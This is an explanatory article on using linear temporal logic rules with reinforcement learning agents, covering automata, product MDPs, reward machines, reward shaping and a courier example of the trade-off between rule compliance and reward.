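# Linear temporal logic specifications for reinforcement learning agents, and the trade-off between compliance and reward

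## Linear temporal logic, reinforcement learning and hidden states

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about events over time, such as "never enter the hazard, and eventually deliver the parcel". In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) learns from experience to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A user may want to give an agent both a reward function and an LTL rule. The reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, so that a fast delivery is worth more than a slow one. The LTL rule specifies what must happen, what must never happen and in what order, without assigning numbers. The two conflict when the behaviour that earns the most reward breaks the rule.

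One could also try to express the rule through rewards. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) consider a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. A designer who uses only rewards must decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a box, when to give rewards, and how much to reward partial progress. They think this confuses stating what the agent should do with giving it signals from which it can learn to do it. Their logical version of the task fits on one line: eventually reach the target, and always avoid obstacles. Writing that line is much easier than working out how much reward the agent loses by following the rule, and how strong a guarantee anyone can give that a trained agent will follow it.

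### Rewards and policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set $S$ of states of the world, a set $A$ of actions, a function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

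A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions. The standard objective is the expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues give a second reading of the same sum: it is the total reward to expect if the run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. For episodes of fixed length one can simply add up the rewards. A planner knows $T$ and computes a good policy from it. A reinforcement learner does not know $T$ and has to estimate what it needs from sampled runs, often in a simulator.

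A reward of the form $R(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, which limits the tasks it can express. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place and then coming back. Halfway along the path, a step towards home is wrong on the way out and right on the way back, but $R(s,a)$ must give it the same value both times. The reward therefore also needs to depend on a record of which stage of the task the agent has reached, and the tools built around LTL provide one.

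### The syntax and semantics of LTL

Pnueli (1977) introduced LTL to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, so "correct" could mean "gives the right output". Pnueli identified two kinds of property that still make sense for a program that should never stop, such as an operating system. Invariance means that something holds throughout, and eventuality means that one situation always leads sooner or later to another, as when every request is eventually granted. His only operators were "eventually" and "always", and "next" and "until" were added later (Vardi, 2025, *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*).

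The building blocks are propositions, basic yes-or-no facts about one time step, such as "the courier is in the hazard". Formulas combine propositions with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or", "implies" ($\to$) and the temporal operators. To judge a formula one needs a sequence that lists, for each step $0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the propositions true at that step. A plain proposition holds at step $i$ if it is on the list for step $i$. For the temporal operators, Vardi (2008) gives these conditions:

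- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$, "next $\varphi$", holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$, "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $j\ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or some later step. It abbreviates $\text{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$.
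- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and every later step. It abbreviates $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg\varphi$.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "Until" is stricter than in everyday English because $\psi$ must eventually hold. In one of Vardi's examples, $\mathbf{G}(\textit{request}\to\mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant})$ requires a grant at or after every request. Another, $\mathbf{G}(\textit{request}\to(\textit{request}\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{grant}))$, also requires the request to stay in place until the grant comes.

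The rule from the opening paragraph, "always not hazard, and eventually delivered", becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{hazard}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}.$$

On a run that never ends, one step into the hazard permanently violates the first half of the specification, but no finite period of avoiding the hazard can prove that this half holds. One delivery satisfies the second half, and no finite wait can prove it false. As long as an observer has seen neither the hazard nor a delivery, they can't tell whether the run satisfies the specification.

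Training usually runs in episodes that end, and LTLf is a version of the logic for such finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, keep the syntax and change only the sequences, which now have a last step. "Always" means "up to the last step", and "eventually" means "by the last step". "Next $\varphi$" is false at the last step because no step follows it. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, slides on specifying rewards, add a "weak next", $\neg\mathbf{X}\,\neg\varphi$, which is true at the last step whatever $\varphi$ is.

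The same formula can mean something different when it is interpreted over finite rather than infinite sequences. Over infinite sequences, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("always eventually $\varphi$") requires $\varphi$ to recur forever, as in a patrol that keeps returning to the gate, while $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold permanently from some point on. Over finite sequences, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas require only that $\varphi$ hold at the last step. A patrol robot could then comply by visiting the gate only at the end of the episode. The courier's rule keeps its plain meaning under LTLf, and whether a run satisfies it is always settled by the end of the episode.

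### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads a sequence. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that ends in an accepting state exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. The courier's rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "waiting", which means the courier has neither delivered nor entered the hazard. "Done", the only accepting state, means the courier has delivered and has never entered the hazard. "Violated" means the courier has entered the hazard at some point.

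| Current state | Next state if *hazard* is true | If only *delivered* is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | violated | done | waiting |
| done | violated | done | done |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

In a run of four steps, the courier leaves the depot, walks down a street, hands over the parcel and steps back into the street. The only proposition that is ever true is *delivered*, and it is true only at the third step. The automaton goes through waiting, waiting, done, done, and the run satisfies the formula. If there is a hazard in the street at the second step, the automaton instead goes through waiting, violated, violated, violated, and remains in the violated state despite the delivery at the third step.

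The table also contains a move from "done" to "violated", because "always" covers the whole episode and a courier could enter the hazard on the way home after delivering. A user who cares only about the outward trip would have to write $\neg\textit{hazard}\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{delivered}$ instead, which allows a hazard at the moment of delivery.

Infinite sequences have no last step, so acceptance must be defined differently. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading the sequence. The same three-state machine works here, because a run that reaches "done" and stays there visits that state infinitely often.

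Three states is a small number, but longer formulas can require many more. Vardi reports that a formula of length $n$ has a Büchi automaton with $2^{O(n)}$ states. That automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can allow several next states and that a sequence is accepted if any series of choices works. This is fine for checking a finished sequence, but it is a problem for an agent that has to act while chance decides what comes next, because the right choice may depend on events that have not happened yet. Removing all the choices adds a second exponential in the worst case. Alechina and Logan note that for LTLf the resulting machine can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, a common compromise in this field. It has an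 initial part and an accepting part, and the only choice is when to jump from the initial part to the accepting part, from which there is no way back.

The automaton reads propositions, while the environment produces states such as positions, speeds and camera images. A labelling function $L$ connects them by mapping each state to the set of propositions true in it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors, which is a useful description because detectors can fail. If the hazard detector misses the hazard, the automaton still moves on to "done", and the system records compliance even though the agent violated the specification. Most of the work in this area assumes a correct labelling function. An exception is *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025),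 where the robot's dynamics are known but there are only probabilities for which propositions hold at each place. The probability of each automaton transition is then the sum of the probabilities of all the labels that would cause it.

With labels in hand, one can run the environment and the automaton side by side. A state of this product is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q$ that of the automaton. When an action takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads the label of $s'$ and moves from $q$ to $\delta(q,L(s'))$, where $\delta$ is its transition table. So

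$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\mathbb{1}\big[\delta(q,L(s'))=q'\big]\;T(s,a,s'),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the label of $s'$ moves the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, and 0 if it does not.

The product is an MDP with at most $|S|\times|Q|$ states, where $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states, and ordinary learning algorithms run on it unchanged. A policy on the product chooses its action from both the environment state and the automaton state, so it can depend on progress. At the same street corner, the courier can turn towards the customer when the automaton is in "waiting" and towards home when it is in "done". The product also handles the there-and-back task that $R(s,a)$ could not handle. The automaton state serves as a finite memory, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) relies on an earlier theorem that policies with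 finite memory suffice for LTL specifications.

The construction comes from model checking, the automatic verification of programs. Vardi explains that to check a program against a formula, one builds the automaton for the *negation* of the formula, combines it with the program, and looks for a run that both allow. If no such run exists, every run of the program satisfies the formula.

Requiring every run to satisfy a formula $\varphi$ is often too strict when outcomes depend on chance. The natural replacement is the satisfaction probability, $\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)$, which is the probability that a run of the policy $\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$. It equals the expected score when each run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. In a small MDP from Jothimurugan and colleagues, one action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. A second action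 leads to a waiting area, from which the agent reaches the goal with some small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. For the formula "eventually goal", the first action has satisfaction probability 0.5 and the second has 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Delay in reaching the goal lowers a discounted return but doesn't affect this probability. In general, no single policy has to maximize both expected return and satisfaction probability, and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) accordingly treats them as two objectives.

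### Hidden states and belief

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its state, but often it does not. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike and the sensors sometimes misclassify a corridor as a corner. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP where the agent receives an observation instead of the state. A POMDP adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

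What the agent can keep is a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the probability of $s'$ before the observation. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ weights this probability by how well the observation fits $s'$, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

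Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The robot can recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts with belief one third in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not observe the goal. Based on the move alone, the formula gives probability 0.067 to cell 1, 0.3 to cell 2, 0.333 to the goal and 0.3 to cell 4. The observation rules out the goal, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without observing the goal, the belief in cell 4 rises to 0.736. The robot now has a fairly good estimate of where it is, although it has only observed that it is not at the goal.

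The belief is a sufficient statistic, so once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would improve its predictions. Policies for POMDPs can therefore map beliefs to actions. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that acting as if the most probable state were the true one, though simpler, is not enough in general, because a good choice can depend on how unsure the agent is. For example, a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark.

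Hidden states can also leave the agent uncertain about the automaton's state. If the agent cannot tell whether it is in the hazard, it cannot tell whether the automaton is in "waiting" or "violated", so its belief has to cover pairs $(s,q)$. This makes planning harder, and for some formulas over infinite runs the central questions become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

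### The courier example

The following decision problem has all of these elements. A courier must deliver a parcel by one of two routes, both of which always end in delivery. The short route gives a task reward (reward apart from the rule) of 10 on arrival, but with probability 0.2 it has a hazard, which a courier taking that route will cross. The courier cannot observe the hazard before choosing, so its belief that there is one is 0.2. The long route gives 6 and has no hazard. The rule is the formula above, always not hazard and eventually delivered.

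| Route | Task reward on arrival | Probability of crossing the hazard | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| long | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The short route gives a reward of 10 whether or not the courier crosses the hazard, so a learner that receives only the task reward has no incentive to avoid a violation. If the courier crosses the hazard without detecting it, it reaches the customer's door with belief 0.8 in "done" and 0.2 in "violated".

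### Three senses of "guarantee"

Papers on this subject use the word "guarantee" freely, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

In the strictest sense, a guarantee is a proof about a known model. In the planning problem that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the planner starts from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. Given the courier's table, one can prove that the long route satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the table omits a hazard on that route, the proof remains valid for the model, but the courier still faces the hazard.

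A learner does not have the model, and the usual guarantee for learners is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). As Jothimurugan and colleagues define it, the user picks an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After enough samples, the learned policy's value must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities, so that the learner can tell when to stop. This guarantee does not ensure compliance, because learning may fail with probability up to $\delta$, and even a near-optimal policy is unlikely to satisfy the specification if the best possible satisfaction probability is low.

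The weakest sense is empirical. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained to follow LTL specifications, defines satisfaction probability as an average over a policy's runs, which a tester can estimate by counting successes. If a thousand independent runs produce no violations, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that conditions in use resemble those in the test.

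Alechina and Logan state that any optimal policy learned with a certain kind of reward built from an LTLf formula "is guaranteed to satisfy" the formula if that is possible. This guarantee covers only optimal policies, and a learner that stops after finitely many samples may not have found one. "Possible" also has to mean that some policy satisfies the formula with certainty. If the courier had only the short route, it could satisfy the formula on most days, but no policy could guarantee it.

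By contrast, Bramblett and Srivastava (2024) write in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* that existing ways of building users' preferences into POMDPs need laborious reward design "and/or do not guarantee compliance". Their examples include methods that reward an agent for following an LTL formula and methods that set a minimum probability of following it. Whether they are right depends partly on what the guarantee covers. A proof that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.95 guarantees that probability, but not that the next run will satisfy the formula.

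There are four main ways to make a reward-seeking agent follow an LTL formula. First, a designer can reward compliance, often through a reward machine (an automaton that outputs rewards), and add this reward, multiplied by a compliance weight, to the task reward. Second, the designer can give the agent the formula as an instruction and train one policy to follow many such instructions. The formula is usually rewritten after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. Third, the designer can set a compliance threshold, a minimum probability of satisfying the formula, and have the agent maximise task reward among the policies that meet it. Fourth, the designer can rule out non-compliant choices in advance and let the agent pursue reward among the rest.

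## Turning the formula into a reward

A designer can reward compliance and still use any standard learning algorithm. The agent learns on the product of the environment and the automaton, where the automaton state serves as memory, and receives a reward of 1 for each episode that ends in an accepting state. Without discounting, a learner that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

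Every reward comes from a program that somebody wrote. That is one reply to a sceptic who could object that turning a formula into a reward brings back the reward design the formula was supposed to replace. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) remark in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* that dirty socks do not reward a robot for picking them up. They propose deriving the reward program from a formula, though they do not strongly claim that a lay person would find the formula easy to write.

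### Subtasks and shared experience

Their method relies on formula progression, the step-by-step rewriting of a formula down to its unfinished part. A proposition becomes "true" or "false" according to the current labels, and $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ becomes $\varphi$. The rule for "until" is

$$\text{prog}(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)=\text{prog}(\psi)\;\vee\;\big(\text{prog}(\varphi)\wedge(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)\big).$$

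Under the weaker courier rule $\neg\textit{hazard}\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{delivered}$, a step with neither a hazard nor a delivery leaves the formula unchanged. A delivery turns the formula into "true", and a hazard without a delivery turns it into "false". The agent receives a reward of 1 at the step where the formula becomes true and 0 at all other steps.

The weaker rule, "not hazard until delivered", is necessary here because Toro Icarte and colleagues use only co-safe formulas, which a finite run can satisfy permanently. "Always not hazard" is not co-safe, because a later step could still violate it.

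The learner is a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can improve its estimates for one policy from steps the agent took while following another. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to learn many tasks. Before training, their algorithm progresses every task through every possible combination of labels and collects the resulting formulas. For example, if the tasks are "get wood, then use the factory" and "get iron, then use the factory", both progress to "use the factory", so the algorithm keeps three sets of estimates, one for each task and one for the shared subtask.

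After every step, the algorithm updates all of these estimates, whichever task the agent was pursuing. For a formula $\psi$ that progresses to $\psi'$ on the labels of the new state $s'$, the update is

$$Q_\psi(s,a)\leftarrow Q_\psi(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r_\psi+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\psi'}(s',a')-Q_\psi(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r_\psi$ is 1 if $\psi'$ is "true" and 0 otherwise. If $\psi'$ is "true" or "false", the term for future value drops out. An agent that stumbles on the factory while looking for wood therefore still learns how to reach the factory.

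Because of the subscript $\psi'$ in the update above, the value of completing a subtask also includes the value of continuing with the rest of the task from there. Hierarchical methods, the main alternative, learn "get wood" and "use the factory" as separate skills and then learn in which order to call them, so the agent walks to the nearest tree even when a slightly more distant one stands next to the factory. With a table of estimates and unlimited exploration, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy for every task. The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the table. In the worst case, the number of subtasks also grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

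Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on grid maps modelled on the game Minecraft, with neural networks in place of the table. They used five random maps and five "adversarial" ones, chosen from 1,000 for having the widest gap between the step-by-step solution and the best overall solution. They compared the method with an ordinary deep Q-learner that received the progressed formula as input and with two hierarchical methods. On ten tasks that each prescribed a strict sequence, the new method learned 27 sets of estimates and reached the optimum on all ten, while the better hierarchical method settled on worse policies, most visibly on the adversarial maps. When they then removed every ordering that the tasks did not need, such as wood before grass, the best achievable reward rose by 8 per cent, which shows that an over-specified formula can lower reward even when the agent follows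 it perfectly.

A third experiment added the safety rule that the agent had to be in a shelter at night. A step outside at night made the formula false and the reward 0. These tasks were considerably harder for every method, but the new method still did best. However, the agent had nothing to gain from breaking the rule, because it was rewarded only for satisfying the formula. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn to comply, but not whether it would keep complying if breaking the rule earned more reward.

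The method also gives the learner the labelling function from the start. The algorithm needs correct labels at every step to work out what the reward would have been under each of the other formulas.

### Reward machines

A formula that gives a reward only once, on completion, cannot express every reward a designer might want. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from the automaton. Their reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next state from the current state and labels, and a function $\delta_r$ that assigns a reward function to each transition between states. In the simplest machines, each of these reward functions is a constant.

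In their running example, a robot has to bring coffee to a desk in an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in $u_0$. Picking up coffee moves it to $u_1$, and then reaching the desk moves it to $u_3$ and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either $u_0$ or $u_1$ moves it to $u_2$, where no further reward is available. Another machine gives a reward of 1 each time the robot completes a round of a four-point patrol, for as long as the robot keeps going.

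A reward machine can distinguish between histories only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns a finite automaton can recognise) can describe the difference. Regular expressions can describe loops, conditions and safety rules, but they cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can give a reward proportional to the number of times an event has occurred since the start.

Learning works as before, except that the algorithm keeps one set of estimates for each machine state instead of one for each formula. Three office tasks with machines of 4, 4 and 5 states need 13 sets. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this algorithm QRM and prove that it also converges to optimal policies when it stores its estimates in tables.

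Drawing these machines by hand is tedious and error-prone. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to generate them. The user writes a list of pairs $(r_1:\varphi_1),\ldots,(r_n:\varphi_n)$, each with a reward and a formula. A translator turns each formula into an automaton and runs all the automata in parallel, and the combined machine outputs the sum of the rewards whose automata are in accepting states. The formulas can be in LTLf, in a version of the logic that refers to the past, in regular expressions, or in parts of some programming and verification languages. Any language can be used if its formulas translate into finite automata, so the same learning algorithm works for all of them. However, the combined machine can be large, with as many states as the product of the sizes of the separate automata.

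The designer must also decide when to give the reward, because the formula doesn't specify this. In Camacho and colleagues' definition, the agent collects the reward at every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. The courier who delivers at the third of four steps and then steps back into the street would collect it twice, and could collect more by delivering early and lingering. Their coffee formula therefore includes a clause that allows the robot, once it has the coffee, to be at the office only at the last step. Giving the reward just once, when the formula first becomes true, works for co-safe formulas because they cannot become false again. Under the courier's original rule, though, the agent would receive the reward at the customer's door, and a hazard on the way home would not reduce it. The safest choice for that rule is to wait until the episode ends, which makes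 the reward rarer and learning slower.

Rules over infinite runs have no final step at which to reward the agent. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening convert the LTL formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, track its state as the agent explores, and reward the agent when the automaton reaches accepting states. An agent that keeps receiving this reward keeps visiting accepting states, as the Büchi condition requires. The constraint works entirely through reward, although the name suggests a hard limit on behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues rightly list the method among those that generate a reward function from a specification. The method also assumes that the states the agent visits are labelled correctly. Whether the policy with the highest total discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula depends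 on how the designer sets the discounting.

### Paying for progress

All of these rewards arrive late, so a robot that has never delivered a coffee has no indication that picking one up was a good idea. A small reward for each stage can address this, but careless rewards create new incentives. If the robot earns a reward for picking up coffee and can put it down again, the best policy may be to repeat the two actions forever.

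Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to every state, and replaces the reward $r(s,a,s')$ with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ is. The core of the argument is a sum that collapses. Over the first $T$ steps of a run, the extra payments add up to

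$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to nothing as the run goes on. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

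On the product of environment and automaton, the potential can depend on the automaton state. One natural choice, which Camacho and some of the same colleagues had used in earlier work on planning, is based on the smallest number of automaton moves needed to reach acceptance. If the potential is minus that number and there is no discounting, going from two remaining moves to one adds 1 to the reward and going back subtracts 1, so the robot that keeps picking up and putting down the coffee gains nothing.

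In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues derive the potential automatically. They treat the reward machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any labels true, and compute the best discounted return from each machine state. For the coffee task with $\gamma=0.9$, this return is 0.9 in the start state, 1 once the robot has the coffee, and 0 after either success or a broken decoration. The potential is the negative of this return. The formula above then adds nothing to the reward for picking up the coffee, 1 for reaching the office with it, 0.09 for each step of waiting in the start state, and 0.9 for stepping on a decoration from the start state.

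The last figure looks like a mistake, since the robot receives an immediate reward for breaking the rule. But the returns of whole runs show why it does no harm:

| Run | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| coffee at the first step, office at the second | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| decoration at the first step | 0 | 0.9 |
| neither, forever | 0 | 0.9 |

Every run gains exactly 0.9. If the potential had had the opposite sign, the robot would have been penalized 0.9 for the broken decoration, but every run would have lost 0.9, and the best policy would again have been the same. So shaping can change how fast an agent learns to comply, but it cannot lower the return from a violation relative to compliance.

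A satisfaction bonus, by contrast, is meant to change the optimum, and whether it does depends on the size of the compliance weight. Suppose the courier's designer adds a weight of 30, paid at the end of each episode that satisfies the rule. The short route is now worth $10+0.8\times 30=34$ and the long route $6+30=36$, so the long route becomes optimal. With a weight of 10, the values are 18 and 16, and the short route remains optimal.

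A bonus and a potential are easy to confuse in code. When an episode stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, so the theorem needs every possible final state to have potential zero. If a programmer gives "done" a potential of 30 and "waiting" and "violated" a potential of 0, and lets the episode end in those states, the result is the satisfaction bonus from the previous paragraph, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged.

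Camacho and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning, QRM, and QRM with shaping in three environments, with 30 runs in each. Shaping sped up learning considerably in the office and on the Minecraft-like map, where the algorithms used tables. It made no difference in the third environment, where an agent moves through a continuous space and must touch coloured balls in the right order. Only this environment used neural networks, and they have no explanation for the result. As with the earlier methods, at every step the agent is either told which propositions are true or can detect this itself.

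### Rules about features the agent lacks

In the experiments described so far, the formula was the whole task. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) consider an outside authority that wants to impose a rule on an agent that already has its own reward. The name comes from the device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The rule may concern things the agent cannot sense. In one of their examples, a robot at a party knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, and earns a reward for each delivery. The rule is that every guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. The robot cannot perceive age or remember who has had what.

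The bolt has its own sensors and runs the automaton for the rule. At each step it sends the agent the current automaton state, plus an additional reward if the formula is satisfied. The agent learns a policy that depends on its own features and the automaton state, and it never sees the propositions. For the courier, this would be like having a dispatcher who reports "waiting", "done" or "violated" without saying why.

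De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of an automaton state $q$ and an agent state $s$. The critical step in the proof is the equation

$$P(q',s',\ell'\mid q,s,\ell,a)=P(q',s',\ell'\mid q,s,a),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the current values of the propositions that only the bolt can see. They justify it by noting that $q'$ can be computed from $q$ and $\ell'$ without $\ell$. That is true, but the equation also needs the next values $\ell'$ to be independent of the current values $\ell$ once $q$, $s$ and $a$ are fixed, and hidden facts often persist. If a guest is a minor now, the guest will be a minor at the next step, and neither the robot's own features nor the automaton state need reveal it before the wine is served. In such a case the agent faces a POMDP, and the theorem does not apply as stated.

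The experiments hardly test this. The simulated party had two guests in fixed, known positions, so the robot could learn which seat should not get alcohol without any notion of age. It converged on a policy that satisfied the rule after about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, the agent observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot learned this within a 5-minute run on a wall of 4 by 6 bricks, and an agent that could only move the paddle was given an hour for a wall of 4 by 5. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that the agent would find a policy consistent with the rule in every experiment, so the results give little evidence of how often learning fails.

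The paper acknowledges that the bolt does not ensure compliance during training or guarantee it afterwards, partly because an authority can ask for something the agent is unable to do. Formally verifying a trained policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which is the work the method lets a designer skip. The designer must also know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are to scale the bolt's rewards, and the paper does not cover how to choose that weight. The bolt, rather than the agent, must observe the propositions, and it must continue to do so after training because it still has to report the automaton state.

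### Graded satisfaction

Potential-based shaping over an automaton rewards the agent for completing a stage, but not for getting closer to the next one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no propositions with numbers between 0 and 1. For a cart that has to keep a pole upright, the proposition "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is vertical and falls to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians. The logical operators become arithmetic operations. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time and "always" takes the smallest, so the value of "always balanced" is the lowest value that "balanced" has had so far.

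They build a monitor that stores these running maxima and minima and rewards the agent at every step with the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. The number of states and transitions in the monitor grows linearly with the length of the formula, rather than doubly exponentially as in the automata. Once the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode, overriding the rewards from all other formulas. If that reward is zero, the agent loses whatever it could still have earned, which is a lot early in an episode but very little near the end.

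Adalat and Belardinelli tested three kinds of reward in twelve standard environments: the handwritten reward that comes with each environment, a reward from a yes-or-no monitor, and a reward from a graded monitor. They measured task completion, a score that the agent never sees, at the end of each episode and averaged it over training. This table shows half of the results.

| Environment | Handwritten reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
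|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (cross ice with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi (collect and drop off a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation (reach a goal, avoid water) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Sokoban (push a box without trapping it) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

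The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in eleven of the twelve environments. The exception was Frozen Lake, although Adalat and Belardinelli write that the graded monitor consistently matches or outperforms the yes-or-no version. They note that in small grid worlds a distance measure can mislead the agent because it ignores obstacles. The handwritten reward had the highest score in nine environments, sometimes by a wide margin. This may be partly because the graded propositions were defined only from what the agent observes and does, while some handwritten rewards use other information. Still, the results do not suggest that agents generally learn better from a formula, even a graded one, than from a reward that somebody has tuned for the task.

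Graded rewards are also not differences of potentials, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If "delivered" has the value 0.9 just outside the customer's door and the episode ends on delivery, a courier could collect more reward by standing there than by ringing the bell. The labelling function must also output how nearly true each proposition is, rather than just whether it is true, and the designer's choice of scale affects what the agent learns.

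### Rewards for an agent with hidden states

In *Leveraging Temporal Structure in Safety-Critical Task Specifications for POMDP Planning*, Liu, Rosen and colleagues drop the assumption that anyone can see which propositions are true while the agent is acting. Labels depend on the environment state, which the agent observes only through noise, so it keeps a belief over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. They make this explicit in a later version of the paper, *Leveraging Temporal Structure in Task Specifications for POMDP Planning*.

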